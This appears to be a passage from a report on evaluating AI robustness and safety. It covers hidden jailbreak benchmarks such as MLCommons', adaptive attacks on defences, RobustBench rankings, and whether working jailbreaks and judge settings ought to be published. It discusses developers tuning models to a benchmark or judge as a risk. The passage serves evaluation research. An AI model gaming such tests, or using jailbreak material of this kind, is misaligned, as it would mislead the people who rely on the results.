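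Hidden tests largely prevent developers from tuning to a benchmark if the organisers limit how often a team can submit. MLCommons hides the attacks in its benchmark, but it took the 264 harmful requests from a public collection of about 12,000, so developers could have trained on them. It plans to switch to a private collection. Even then, hiding the test protects only against tuning. If the attacks are all of familiar types, a good score is little evidence of robustness to new ones.

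Adaptive evaluation deals better with threats missing from a benchmark, because researchers look for weaknesses in each defence instead of running a fixed list of attacks. The MeanSparse network's drop from 75.28% to 73.10% shows that such a search can change which defence ranks first. But a popular defence attracts more of these searches than an obscure one, and each search can lower its score but never raise it, so a ranking by lowest known accuracy may favour defences that few people have examined. Publishing the standard score alongside the lowest one, as RobustBench does, is a good compromise. The organisers could also record how much effort went into each additional attack.

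Outside researchers can't check a hidden test, and developers learn less from it about how to fix a failure. But publishing working jailbreaks helps attackers, particularly against models with downloadable weights, which nobody can repair centrally. Controlled access seems justified for the attack prompts. The case is weaker for the judge's configuration, because doubts about the judge are the main reason to distrust the results. MLCommons withholds the configuration so that developers can't tune their models to the judge, but it could still publish the judge's error rates separately for plain and attacked prompts without revealing how the judge works.

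The tested platforms may also be unrepresentative. Maple and colleagues chose models by number of downloads from those one hosting company offered. This rule is easy to reproduce, but it excludes the closed models that many people use. Two of the ten selected models dropped out because the company changed its service. The benchmark covers only single text messages, so it would miss the forbidden tool calls from section seven. RobustBench doesn't vary the platform at all.

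Domain-specific modules could address part of this problem and limit the number of evaluations. Every team would run a small common core of tests, and a hospital would add a module with X-rays from several scanners and a metric that reflects the harm of each error. An image-sharing site would add compressed and re-photographed pictures. A real drawback is that systems from different fields would be comparable only on the core. But MultiRobustBench needed 2,880 evaluations for one small dataset without varying the platform or the context, so a single benchmark that covers every field in that detail is unrealistic.
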